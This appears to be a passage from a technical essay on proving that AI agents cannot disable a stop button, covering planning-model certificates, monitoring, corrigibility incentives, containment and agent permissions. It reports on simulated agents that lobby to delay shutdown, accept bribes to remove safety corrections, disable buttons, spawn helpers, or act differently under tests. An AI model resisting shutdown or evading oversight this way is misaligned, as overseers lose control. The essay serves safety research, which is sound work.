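| Deficient or incorrect precondition | 27 | Only if the model requires something the world does not |
| Deficient or incorrect effect | 26 | Only if an add is missing or a delete is false |
| Superfluous precondition | 10 | Yes |
| Superfluous effect | 6 | Only if it is a delete |
| Incorrect or missing action | 7 | Yes, if the action is missing or too restricted |
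| Incorrect or missing type of fact | 6 | Depends on the actions that use it |
| Different wording, same meaning | 9 | No |

The superfluous preconditions are always dangerous errors. Most of the other categories include both dangerous and harmless errors, because the researchers had no reason to separate them.

Newer systems do much better. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes one action at a time, checks it, and revises the whole action model when planners fail to solve a sample problem with it. On ten sets of competition problems, the resulting action models let a planner solve 93% to 95% of the test problems, but at most 47% of those in the hardest set. The action models contained 98% to 99% of the correct preconditions and 97% of the correct effects.

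These figures are little help in judging certificates. A missing precondition is harmless, so finding 99% of preconditions doesn't make a safety proof more reliable. The 3% of effects that are missing could matter if some are add effects. Liu and colleagues also didn't count invented preconditions or deletes, which can break a certificate. Their method is unlikely to remove the most dangerous of these, because it stops revising once a planner solves the sample problem, and a false precondition on cut-wire would never block an ordinary delivery.

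Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, check how many plans from the correct model work in the generated one, and how many from the generated model work in the correct one. The first check matters more for a safety proof, because a real plan that fails in the generated model shows that the generated model is too restrictive. Their main results average the two checks. With 20 attempts in each of eight domains, the most successful combination of language model and feedback produced 46 perfect scores out of 160. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, measure the two directions separately for 30 drone domains, which is more useful here. But passing either check on ordinary tasks doesn't show that the model includes every way to disable a stop button.

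All of these benchmarks give the language model the list of actions, so they hardly test whether it would think of an action that nobody mentioned. Such omissions are common when a system has to find the actions itself. *UniDomain* (2025) builds planning models from demonstrations of real robots, and critical actions were missing from 39% of the models that failed. Its feedback loop repaired all of these failures, but the loop uses test problems to find them, so an action that no test problem requires could stay missing.

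Language models are unreliable at checking this work too. When Hu and colleagues asked one to judge whether planning models contained errors of meaning, it was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A planning model that looks right can also mislead human reviewers. *Agent2World* (2025) reports that planning models generated in one step were 83% similar to the correct text, but fewer than half could run. Language models are also inconsistent at repair. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter language model repaired one faulty domain perfectly and scored zero on another. Most of these experiments used small or older language models, so the strongest current ones may well do better.

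The direction rule suggests a safer way to use language models. Engineers can let a language model freely introduce new actions and add effects, and remove preconditions and delete effects, because these changes can make a proof fail but can't lead to a false certificate. They need other evidence only for the new preconditions and delete effects it proposes.

Several independently written models can be merged similarly if they use the same facts. The engineers keep every action and every add effect that appears in any of the models, but keep a precondition or delete effect only if it appears in every version of that action. If at least one model allows everything that can happen in the world, so does the merged model. Majority voting, which Liu and colleagues test as a baseline, could rule out things that can happen. For example, if two of three models lack the action that cuts the wire,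 the merged model will lack it too.

### Neural world models

A neural world model is a network that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and an action. It usually stores the situation as a long list of numbers, so it has no preconditions or effect lists to test. Some researchers also ask language models to predict the next state, but Hu and colleagues warn that errors build up over successive predictions and are hard to trace.

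Before running a reachability test, engineers would need a readout, a second program that examines the numbers and reports which facts are true. A readout can miss a true fact or report a false one, and only the first mistake is dangerous. If it misses that the hatch is open, the robot may be able to do something that is impossible in the resulting action model. If it wrongly reports that the hatch is open, at worst the test fails to reach a verdict.

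The readout should therefore report a fact as true whenever it might be, even if that means reporting both hatch-open and hatch-shut. Developers normally tune such programs for overall accuracy, which weights both mistakes equally. The drawback of the cautious setting is that if the readout often can't determine where the robot is, it will report the robot at the panel with the hatch open, and wire-cut will stay undecided.

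Getting the actions is harder. Engineers could run the network many times and record the transitions it predicts, but that would give a pessimistic model, which contains only the transitions someone happened to try. For an unreachability proof, the actions must cover every list of numbers the readout would describe in the same way, including lists that never came up in the runs. Even then, the proof would be about the network's predictions, and the real hatch may do something the network never predicts.

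The results in *UniDomain* suggest that planning depends heavily on getting the starting state right. The system has to get facts from images, though it isn't a neural world model. Misplaced or misidentified objects caused 53% of its robots' planning failures by giving the planner a wrong starting state. In another 33%, the action model lacked an action or a type of fact that the task needed.

### Testing, monitoring and withdrawal

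The hatch certificate depends on six lines that make claims about the world, and one short run can test them all. The engineers install a dummy wire, then have the robot pull the lever and try to cut the wire from there. The robot then walks to the panel, and they check that the hatch has shut and that the lever is out of reach. From the panel, the robot tries to pull the lever and to cut the wire through the shut hatch. Finally, it walks back, and they check that it can no longer reach the panel. The three attempts at actions the model forbids should all fail.

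A run like this takes little work compared with testing every line of a large model, but it shows only what happened that day. The spring may stick next month, and the robot may fail to cut through the hatch only because its blade is blunt. The engineers can repeat the run after repairs and software updates, and with every tool the robot might carry, but they can't test an action they don't know exists.

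Monitoring can catch some of what the model leaves out. After each action, a separate program compares the state the model predicts with what the sensors show. Weber and Bryce's agent, Goalie, learns from such observations. If an action succeeds while a possible precondition is false, Goalie concludes that the action doesn't require it. If a fact becomes false after an action that might delete it, Goalie concludes that the action does delete it. When its plans took these possible preconditions and effects into account, Goalie failed less often and took fewer actions overall. But it updates only the possibilities it was given, so it would learn nothing from an effect that nobody listed. A safety monitor has to compare the whole state, and it needs sensors that the agent cannot tamper with.

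When the monitor finds a mismatch, the engineers should withdraw the certificate until someone has found the cause. Meanwhile, they should stop relying on the claim that the wire is safe and protect it another way, for example by cutting power to the robot's tool. Withdrawing the certificate is safer even though some mismatches are harmless. If the robot fails to walk to the panel, the model has allowed too much, and the certificate still holds. But the failure can have an unexpected cause, such as a cable around the robot's wheel, and the same cable may be holding the hatch open.

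Monitoring helps more the earlier the mismatch appears. Suppose the robot follows the plans in the six-line table. If the lever is still within reach after the walk to the panel, or the panel after the walk to the lever, the monitor can detect the mistake two actions before the robot cuts the wire. If the hatch stays open or the lever works from a distance, the monitor can detect the mistake only one action before the cut. If the model is wrong about either precondition of cut-wire, the mistake shows only once the wire is cut. Monitoring cannot protect against those last two mistakes, so the engineers have to test both preconditions before the robot starts work.

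Even a long record without mismatches covers only the transitions the robot has used. A noisy sensor can also cause so many false alarms that operators start to ignore them, so engineers need a quick way to recheck the sensor before restarting the robot.

When the engineers find a real mismatch, they correct the model and run the tests again. Sometimes the corrected model has a certificate too. If the spring has failed, the corrected model has no certificate, and the engineers have to mend the hatch.

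## Using the result in an argument for corrigibility

The proofs so far concern what an agent is able to do, but corrigibility also concerns what it has reason to do. A corrigible agent leaves its stop button alone even when the button is within reach. A proof of no influence can support a claim about the agent's reasons if the engineers run the test on the model that the agent itself uses to choose its plans.

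### From no influence to no preference

Take a robot that chooses plans by predicting their outcomes in an action model. The argument has four steps:

1. The robot compares plans only by the outcomes that its planning model predicts.
2. A certificate proves that, in this model, the robot has no influence on X.
3. So after the same outside events, X has the same value whichever plan the robot followed.
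4. So the robot never prefers one plan to another because of what the plan does to X.

Step 3 follows directly from the definition of noninterference.

Step 4 replaces the values of X in one plan's predicted outcome with the values X would have had under another plan. The values are the same, so the plan's score doesn't change. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses this replacement to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has such an incentive over X if the replacement would change the expected score of each of its best policies.

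Step 4 rules out only plans chosen in order to change X. The robot can still care about X and respond to it. For example, if its model predicts that someone will press the stop button at noon, it can put down its load at 11:55.

The argument also assumes that the probability of each outside event doesn't depend on the robot's actions. Suppose the robot expects a 10% chance of a press if the operator sees it drop a parcel, and a 1% chance otherwise. The paired test gives both copies the same presses, so it finds no influence, but the robot still has a reason to drop parcels out of the operator's sight. The engineers have to model such reactions with facts like operator-worried.

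Many other approaches to corrigibility try to change what the agent wants, which is difficult. Suppose a robot can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely, and its choice affects nothing else. It will make a press less likely if it prefers to keep running, and more likely if it prefers to be shut down. We can count on it to leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two, and a robot with a task usually has one.

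A patient robot will even give up a delivery to avoid being shut down. Suppose it would rather make two deliveries tomorrow than one today, and is indifferent between spending a day idle and spending it shut down. It then prefers making two deliveries tomorrow to making one today and then being shut down, so it will skip today's delivery if that keeps it running.

The no-influence argument holds even if the robot has these preferences, because all its options give the same chance of a press in its planning model. Preferring to keep running therefore gives it no reason to choose one option over another.

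### Which model the certificate has to be about

For this argument, it doesn't matter whether the planning model is true. Carey likewise judges what an agent intends by a model of its beliefs, even where they differ from reality. A proof about the world and a proof about the planning model therefore support different conclusions:

| | The planning model rules out changing X | The planning model allows changing X |
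|---|---|---|
| **The agent cannot change X** | It cannot change X and has no reason to try | It may try and fail, perhaps damaging something else |
| **The agent can change X** | It will not plan to, but may do so by accident or learn how | It may change X on purpose |

A mistake in the action model that invalidates a proof about the world can be harmless in an argument for corrigibility. Suppose the hatch has no spring, and the robot plans only with the pessimistic model learned from three successful actions. That model gave a false certificate that the wire was safe, but the robot still never walks to the panel with the hatch open, because the model doesn't allow it.

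This robot won't cut the wire by accident either. Every transition in a pessimistic model is real, so if the robot follows its plans and nothing else interferes, it stays in states that the model predicts. The protection lasts only as long as the robot keeps using that model. If the robot ever sees itself walk to the panel with the hatch open, the learning program will add that transition to the model.

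### Accidents, neglect and workarounds

Most planning models are not pessimistic in this strict sense, so an agent can change X without meaning to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, study this problem in agents trained to have no incentive to control a "delicate" variable, one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. They point out that removing the incentive is enough only if the variable is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut even when used as a mallet.

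In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated systems that recommend articles. Users become more interested in whatever they see, so a system can get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. The researchers removed this incentive by scoring the systems as if their recommendations had not affected anyone's tastes. Tastes then changed more slowly, and the recommendations were almost as accurate. But even a system that recommended articles at random changed tastes somewhat.

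Farquhar and colleagues call proving stability an open challenge. For the robot, an unreachability proof in a true action model would be more than enough to show stability, because it rules out accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. But this again requires the action model to be true of the world.

A second problem is that a robot has no reason to look after the button if its model contains nothing it can do about the button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent whose reward function, the rule that scores its results, cannot change in its model. The agent has perfect knowledge and unlimited intelligence, but it devotes no resources to protecting its reward function because it has nothing to gain by doing so. We want this result if we are worried about tampering. But Soares and colleagues also want a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures,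 or at least report them, and this agent has no reason to do either.

The robot could also make the button useless without touching it. Testing motors-off, the end of the chain, catches a cut wire or a blocked relay, but not a robot that gets a second robot to carry on with the job, because the first robot's motors still stop. Carey avoids this by counting an agent as shut down only when any agents it created have shut down too. In an action model, the engineers would need facts for every machine the robot can start, and the protected fact would have to cover all of them.

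### True or false, the model causes trouble

An agent that learns may revise its planning model, and a certificate for the old model doesn't cover the new one. If the engineers control the model file, they can require every revision to pass the test before the robot uses it. But if the robot discovers that the spring has broken, the corrected model fails the test, and the engineers have to repair the spring or make the robot plan with a model they know is false.

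This creates a dilemma for the whole argument. If the planning model is true, the agent cannot change X whatever it wants. All the protection then comes from containment, which relies on limits to what the agent can do, and the argument about preferences seems unnecessary. If the model is false, the agent leaves X alone out of ignorance, and a better-informed agent would drop the model.

The first half of the dilemma is slightly too strong. Engineers can never be certain that a model is true, so it helps if the robot believes it cannot affect the button, because then it won't look for mistakes in the model. But this belief isn't an independent second layer of protection if the robot and the engineers use the same model. If the robot happens to discover an omission, the engineers lose both the proof about the world and the proof about the robot's preferences.

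The second half is more serious for capable agents. We usually want an agent to learn how the world works, but the argument would require it never to learn one particular thing. Keeping that knowledge from the agent would be difficult, because facts about relays and wires are connected to many other things it needs to know.

### Planning as if the button didn't matter

One reply is to let the agent know the truth but make it choose plans as if something else were true. Holtman tested such a design in a simulated car factory. In each step, the agent could build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby. Petrol cars earned 2 points each and electric cars 1. People would eventually press a button to stop petrol production, after which each new petrol car lost the agent 2 points. Without lobbying, they pressed it after the sixth of 25 steps.

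The agent had no instruction to resist the button, but it lobbied to delay the press whenever it had any power to do so. Lobbying power here is the number of steps by which one lobbying action can move the press:

| Lobbying power | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Built petrol cars until the press |
| 0.2 | Lobbied once |
| 0.5 | Lobbied in every step but the last before the press |
| 2 | Lobbied every other step from the sixth; the press never came |
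| 5 | Lobbied every fifth step from the sixth; the press never came |

Changing the rewards can stop the lobbying, but only if the new value is exactly right. With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent stopped lobbying when electric cars earned 2 points each after the press. At 1.5 points it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 points it lobbied for an earlier one.

Holtman's solution makes the agent calculate the right compensation itself. Let *V*ₙ be the score it could expect if it kept its normal rewards, and *V*ₛ the score it can expect under the new rewards after a press. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a bonus of

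*V*ₙ − *V*ₛ.

The agent then earns *V*ₛ, so its expected total is *V*ₙ, the same as if nobody had pressed the button. With this correction, the agent didn't lobby at any of the powers shown, from 0.2 to 5, and it switched to electric cars as soon as someone pressed the button.

The agent knows exactly when the button will be pressed, but broadly speaking it plans as if that will never happen. Holtman warns that this description fails in some unusual cases. In one run, the agent gave up a step of production just before the press to improve the petrol line, which it then never used. This is a drawback of the design, but it also shows how the design avoids the second half of the dilemma. The false assumption affects how the agent scores its plans, not what it predicts, so learning more about the button doesn't remove the assumption.

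The agent could still remove the correction by rewriting its own reward function. Holtman shows that it usually has a reason not to, because it judges the rewrite by its current reward function, and a successor with different goals would usually score worse. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep the correction. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted the correction. It refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 points for changing the reward function raised the number of cars it required to 5,006.

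### What the simulation leaves open

The agent in the simulation was also indifferent to the button's survival. Holtman gave it the option of disabling the button. If disabling it reduced car production in that step by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If it made no difference to production, the agent might or might not disable it. If it increased production by 1%, the agent always either disabled the button or pressed it. Holtman therefore recommends designing the button so that disabling it takes a lot of resources. For example, the agent could need regular signed messages from a control centre to continue with its normal goal. But the button's safety then depends on physical and digital security, so the argument relies on containment again.

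The agent also neglected its equipment in another run. It was going to lose its ability to build electric cars at step 10, and it could prevent this early on by giving up one car. It didn't, because electric cars would be useful only after the press. When the press came, it could soon build nothing useful. The agent was similarly indifferent to whether a second assembly line had a way to stop. Holtman fixed both problems by adding a large penalty whenever the agent would be unable to earn a minimum score under the new rewards. But a second line that made only petrol engines would not trigger the penalty, because the rewards counted finished cars.

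These simulations show that the correction works as intended in a small world where the agent has perfect knowledge. Holtman also proves that it works in a broad class of worlds, assuming among other things that the agent's actions preserve its reward function. The results don't show how to train a learning system to apply the correction, or how to find the button in a model that the system has built itself.

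Engineers could apply a similar idea to an explicit action model by editing the copy that the robot plans with. In the office example, where the robot can lock the operator out, pressing the button would work in the edited copy whether or not the office was open. The paired test would then prove that the robot has no influence on the button in its planning model. This check would be useful because the engineers might have missed an indirect way for the robot to affect the button.

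But the edited model can make an accident more likely. Suppose locking the office saves a little on heating. The robot will lock it for that reason alone, because its planning model no longer includes the effect on the operator. A robot that knew about that effect and wanted to remain stoppable would leave the office unlocked.

A small example from Farquhar and colleagues has the same structure. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The agent earns 1 point for going the long way and 10 for taking the short path once the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent that plans as if the person will stay put goes the long way, because pushing gains it nothing. But if this second agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by mistake, it then takes the short path, benefiting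 from an accident it had no reason to cause.

### Preparing for both answers

Carey describes a variation called causal indifference, proposed by Jessica Taylor, that deals with some of the neglect. Let *H* be the operator's instruction, with 0 meaning "shut down" and 1 meaning "continue". The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[*R*ₙ | do(*H* = 1)] + E[*R*ₛ | do(*H* = 0)].

Here E is the expected value, *R*ₙ is the agent's normal reward and *R*ₛ is its reward for shutting down. "Do" means that the calculation sets the instruction regardless of what the agent did beforehand. The agent therefore prepares for both instructions but gains nothing by influencing which one it gets. Unlike an agent that plans as if no shutdown will come, it has a reason to keep its stopping mechanism working and to avoid creating helpers that won't stop.

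This is closer to what a no-influence certificate provides. The certificate requires only that the robot's actions make no difference to whether somebody presses the button, so the robot doesn't have to assume that nobody will. If the planning model also includes what happens after a press, and the robot's goals give weight to stopping properly, the robot can prepare for a press without having any reason to cause or prevent one.

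A causally indifferent agent still has no particular reason to keep the operator informed, and an operator who doesn't know what the robot is doing may not know when to stop it. In a chapter written with Tom Everitt, Carey sets out three conditions that together guarantee that people do at least as well, on average, as some acceptable baseline:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the operator tells it to.
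- **Vigilance:** the operator asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better than continuing.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does not leave people below the baseline on average.

A no-influence proof for motors-off helps show obedience, because it shows that the robot cannot prevent a button press from stopping the motors. It doesn't prove vigilance, since the robot may be hiding damage from the operator. It doesn't prove caution either, since a robot that stops while holding a heavy load over a walkway obeys the button but puts people in danger.

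The safety researcher Alex Turner proposed another test, called non-obstruction, about what would happen if people changed their minds. In Carey's version, people must do at least as well with the agent running as they would if it shut down, whatever they might want. Carey proves that an agent passes this test, for every change of mind that doesn't make the operator less vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A no-influence proof is similarly broad in that it covers every sequence of button presses, and therefore whatever the operator might decide to do with the button. But it doesn't show whether the result is good for anyone.

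### Causal diagrams as a coarser test

The causal influence diagrams that Carey uses offer a simpler way to check for some of these incentives. A diagram has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects, and it marks which nodes are the agent's decisions and which are its goals. The engineers don't need to know how strong any effect is. They only follow the arrows:

| Paths in the diagram | What it proves |
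|---|---|
| No path from the decision to X | X is the same under every policy |
| A path from the decision to X, but none from X to the goal | The agent has no reason to control X, but may change it as a side effect |
| A path from the decision through X to the goal | Nothing; the agent may have a reason to control X |

The first row corresponds to the no-influence claim. Like the test on the causal graph of an action model, it is coarser than the reachability tests. A diagram of the hatch example would contain a path from the robot's decision to the wire, although the robot never gets the chance to cut it.

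The second row has no counterpart in the planning tests, because an ordinary action model doesn't record what the agent values. Engineers who know the robot's goal could still use this row. If they can't prove that the robot can't affect a door, they may be able to show that nothing the robot values depends on the door. That would rule out deliberate tampering but not accidents.

Carey proves that no test using only the diagram's arrows can improve on these path tests. Whenever a path through X to the goal exists, some system with the same diagram gives the agent an incentive to control X, but the system the engineers are studying may not. An explicit action model contains more information than the arrows, so it can settle some cases that a diagram leaves open.

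Carey works with causal diagrams, Holtman with reward functions and Nayebi with a ranked set of goals. None of the three uses mutexes or other planning invariants. Applying a planning certificate to an agent's preferences is an inference that combines their arguments with the earlier planning results.

### Any program, or a finite model

Nayebi's result that no program can check every agent for corrigibility doesn't rule out these proofs, which concern finite action models:

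| What the engineers check | Number of steps | Can a program always find the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in any environment | Unlimited | No |
| Any agent in any environment | Fixed | Yes, by trying every possible run, if each run has finitely many outcomes |
| A finite action model | Unlimited | Yes, but it may take very long |

Nayebi concludes that practical oversight has to restrict agents to a class that programs can check, accept statistical guarantees, or combine incentives with ways to detect and respond to problems. Nayebi develops the last two options. The impossibility result still holds when the checker can use the results of the main methods researchers have proposed for supervising advanced AI, such as having two systems debate each other.

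Nayebi states that, for a fixed number of steps, a program using random choices can check safety in polynomial time. The agent's owner could then prove the result to an inspector without revealing the agent's code or its users' data. The claim about checking looks too strong, because Nayebi defines safety as a probability of exactly zero that the agent misbehaves within those steps. Suppose an agent's environment tosses forty coins, and the agent misbehaves after only one particular sequence of heads and tails. Random test runs would find that sequence about once in a trillion attempts, so sampling can show only that misbehaviour is rare. Deciding in general whether such a sequence exists is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, which no known method does quickly in every case.

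A reachability proof covers rare action sequences as well as common ones, but it applies only to agents that meet the restriction Nayebi considers unrealistic. A warehouse robot with a fixed list of commands already meets this restriction, though, and its owners may have little reason to give it a more flexible planner.

### Whether language-model agents have a model to test

The argument requires a planning model that the engineers can examine, and a language model that controls tools usually doesn't have one. It generates the next action from text, and any predictions about the consequences are spread across billions of parameters.

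Some systems combine a language model with an ordinary planner. The language model chooses a goal, such as delivering a parcel, and the planner works out the steps from an explicit action model. Engineers can test the action model, but the result doesn't cover the language model's reasons for choosing the goal. Suppose the action model doesn't connect the office door to the stop button. The language model may have learned in training that people can't press a button in a locked room. If it gives the planner the goal of locking the door for that reason, the system as a whole has a preference about the button even though the planner has none.

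Engineers could try to reconstruct a language model's predictions from its behaviour. If they offer an agent the same reward for opening the hatch or repairing the lever, its choice suggests which task it predicts it is more likely to complete. Many such choices could reveal much about what it predicts its actions will do. An agent that succeeds at many different tasks must be getting many of these predictions right, so there are probably predictions to reconstruct.

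But a reconstruction would need to be extremely accurate to support the no-influence argument. If it can be wrong by one percentage point, it can't distinguish an agent that believes it has no influence on the button from one that believes it has a 0.5% chance of disabling the button. An agent that strongly preferred to keep running might act on that chance. It might also choose differently during the tests if it worked out what they were for.

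Even for a simple program, it may be unclear which model to test. Carey gives the example of a program that learns to predict the total reward from each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If we treat the whole program as an agent seeking reward, it has an incentive to influence its future situation, but if we treat only the last part, which picks the highest prediction, as the agent, any influence on the future is a side effect. The program behaves identically under both descriptions, so choosing the second doesn't make it safer.

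A language-model agent can also change its expectations in the middle of a task. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, for example, the models learned of their shutdown only partway through the work. A certificate for such an agent would have to cover whatever it might believe after reading any message, file or web page it could encounter.

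## Using the result in an argument for containment

Containing an agent means limiting what it can do, whatever it wants or believes. A containment argument therefore avoids the last problem with the corrigibility argument, which is that it needs a planning model engineers can read. Engineers can list a language model's tools even if nobody understands why it chooses its tool calls.

The action model must allow everything that can happen in the world, including whatever other people and machines might do for the agent.

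*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes language-model agents in nearly this form. It replaces the transcript of prompts, calls and replies with a short list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory, and uses a finite catalogue of tool calls. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the current facts and the call. If the result also depends on which folder the call names, engineers have to split the call into several actions or add a fact.

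### The premises and their evidence

The conclusion, that the protected fact will not change, needs four premises:

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **Coverage:** the model allows everything that the agent, other people and other machines can do to the facts | A complete list of commands and of people with access, and tests of each limit the proof relies on |
| **Start:** the real starting state is one of the model's starting states | An inspection just before the agent starts, and after every restart |
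| **Proof:** the certificate is valid for this model | A run of a verified checker |
| **Meaning:** the protected fact stands for the harm the engineers care about | A trace of the whole chain, for example from the button to the motors |

All four premises have to hold. Suppose the engineers estimate a 5% chance that the model omits something important, a 1% chance that the starting state is wrong, a 1% chance that they chose the wrong fact and a 0.01% chance that the checker is faulty. The chance that at least one premise fails is at most 7.01%. Improving the checker would hardly change that figure, so the engineers should spend their effort on the model's coverage.

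Inspecting the agent cannot show that a list of its abilities is complete, so it helps to have a mechanism that enforces the list. If a small controller passes four commands to the robot's motors and rejects all others, the engineers can examine the controller instead of trying to imagine everything the agent might think of. They still have to determine what the four commands can do in unusual situations and whether the agent has any other way to affect the world.

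Many current agents have no fixed list of actions. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools provided by programs called servers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all the applications hosting these agents enable new tools while the agent is running, and that GitHub's official server alone offers over 90 tools. It recommends an allowlist that blocks each unapproved tool until someone has reviewed it. The reviewer could also check whether the existing certificate still holds when the new action is added.

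A tool can also do more than its description suggests. According to *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025), MCP servers often run on the user's own computer with high privileges, and nothing built into the system limits what they can access. A safety proof must therefore count everything the computer lets such a tool do among the tool's possible effects.

If an argument for containment relies on a control such as a monitor or an allowlist to keep the action model true, the protected facts should include that control's settings.

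### Rights as facts

Computer security researchers have studied a containment question since the 1970s. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a subject, such as a user or program, can ever acquire a particular right to an object, such as a file. Their model keeps all current rights in a table called an access matrix. Commands test for certain rights and then change the table through six basic operations, which enter or delete a right, or create or delete a subject or an object (Langweg, lecture notes).

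Most of this translates directly into an action model:

| Access control | Action model |
|---|---|
| Subject *s* has right *r* to object *o* | A fact |
| The rights a command tests for | Preconditions |
| Entering a right | An add effect |
| Deleting a right | A delete effect |
| Can *s* ever acquire *r* to *o*? | Is the fact reachable? |
| Creating a subject or an object | New facts, which a finite model doesn't have |

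A model with 20 subjects, 500 objects and four rights has 40,000 facts. If no command creates anything, the model is finite, so an exhaustive search would eventually answer the question. The *h*² test would have to track about 800 million pairs of facts, which fit in 100 megabytes.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can answer the question for every system whose commands can create subjects and objects. Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, explains the proof by using a protection system to imitate a Turing machine. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's tape. One right records the symbol in the cell, another links the cell to the next, and a third shows where the machine is reading and what state it is in. Each command carries out one step of the computation by testing and replacing a few of these rights. The tape is endless, so when the machine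 moves past the last cell represented so far, a command creates another subject. Some subject acquires the right that stands for "halted" exactly when the machine halts, so a program that could always answer the question would solve the halting problem.

Delete relaxation is not enough to handle an unlimited supply of new objects. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the safety question remains undecidable even when commands never remove anything.

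### Restrictions that make the question easy

Harrison and colleagues found that the question becomes decidable if each command performs only one basic operation. A command that creates a subject cannot also give it rights, so all new subjects start out identical. Any sequence of commands that uses several new subjects to obtain a right can therefore be changed to use just one in their place. The model needs only one extra subject, so it is finite again.

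This result's history is a good reason to have a program check proofs. Researchers widely regard Harrison and colleagues' work as foundational, but Tripunitara and Li found that its proof of the restricted question's difficulty wrongly assumed that rights never need to be taken away, and they published a corrected proof.

A different restriction makes the question much easier without limiting the number of new objects. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, in which a program can decide security in time proportional to the system's size. In this kind of system, called take-grant, a subject can obtain rights in two main ways. Ann can copy any right Ben has if she has the "take" right over him, and Ben can give Ann any right he has if he has the "grant" right over her. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights.

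When every party is a subject, Ann can obtain a right exactly when a chain of take and grant links connects her to someone who has it. The direction of the links doesn't matter, because cooperating subjects can pass a right through something they create together. A program can check for a chain by following the links, without listing the possible states. This test assumes that everyone on the chain cooperates. That is the right assumption for containment, where the engineers don't want to rely on anyone's refusal, though it may be unrealistic in an office.

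A similar restriction works for AI agents that create helpers. If an agent can give a helper only rights that the agent already has, and helpers follow the same rule, then no helper ever has a right that the first agent lacked, however many helpers there are. Engineers can prove this invariant from the action template, because creating a helper cannot make it false.

But the helpers may be able to do harm with rights they are allowed to have. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a confidential document and send messages outside the company. Neither permission prevents the agent from sending the document outside. The engineers should therefore guard against the outcome "document sent outside" as well as controlling the individual rights.

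### An operator who can say yes

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and a separate stop service can shut it down. The operator can edit the stop service's settings, but the agent cannot. The engineers list the agent's commands and find that none makes agent-may-edit true. They then use *h*¹ to prove that the agent can never change the settings.

However, one of those commands sends a request to the operator, and the model doesn't include what the operator can do in reply. A more complete model has these actions:

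| Action | Who takes it | Preconditions | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| send-request | Agent | agent-running | requested |
| grant-edit | Operator | requested | agent-may-edit |
| change-settings | Agent | agent-running, agent-may-edit | settings-changed |

The agent can now change the settings in three steps. If the engineers leave grant-edit out of the model because they expect a careful operator to refuse every time, they are relying on a prediction about a person, and the certificate is no evidence for that prediction.

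A better solution is to change the system so that the agent never has the right while it is running. The operator can grant the right only during maintenance, when the agent is paused, and restarting the agent revokes it.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| begin-maintenance | agent-running | maintenance | agent-running |
| grant-edit | maintenance | agent-may-edit | nothing |
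| end-maintenance | maintenance | agent-running | maintenance, agent-may-edit |
| change-settings | agent-running, agent-may-edit | settings-changed | nothing |

In the starting state, only agent-running is true. *h*² first proves that the agent is never running during maintenance, and then that it never has the right to edit while running, so change-settings is never applicable. The proof has the same structure as the one for the hatch.

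Requests no longer appear in the model because they make no difference. The proof holds even if the agent persuades the operator to grant every request. But it depends on the software cancelling the right at every restart. If the operator can choose to keep the right in place, the model needs a second version of end-maintenance, and the agent can then change the settings in four steps.

The operator could still edit the settings because the agent asked. If the engineers add this edit to the model as an action, settings-changed becomes reachable, which is correct because someone has to maintain the stop service. A containment proof can show that the agent never holds the right to edit the settings, but it can't rule out the operator following the agent's bad advice.

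### Static analysis of AI agents' permissions

Researchers have recently begun to analyse AI agents' permissions before the agents run. Most of their tools don't use planning invariants, but several check reachability.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents built as workflow graphs, whose nodes are steps such as calling a language model, using a tool or asking a person for approval. To check whether an agent can use a sensitive tool without approval, the program deletes every approval step and follows the remaining arrows from the start. If it can still reach the tool, it reports the path. The program took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It found that 55% of 18 workflows broke a rule requiring human approval, but the researchers built these workflows themselves, so the figure doesn't show how common such faults are in practice.

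The result depends on the program reading the graph correctly. For one of the four frameworks it supports, the program uses the names of steps to help recognise human review. If it misclassified an automatic step as human review, it could miss a path without approval. Xavier and colleagues also warn that the result may no longer hold if the graph changes while the agent is running. The check proves only that the agent has to ask for approval. An argument for containment should keep the approval steps in the graph, because people can approve things they shouldn't.

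*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) comes closer to a containment proof. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability. Metere treats the language model as an adversary that may request anything, and relies on a gate to block requests outside the skill's declared capabilities. For the scripts, the method computes a set that includes every effect they could have, then checks that everything in the set is on the declared list. The system that runs the agent rechecks the evidence at start-up, so it doesn't have to trust whoever produced that evidence.

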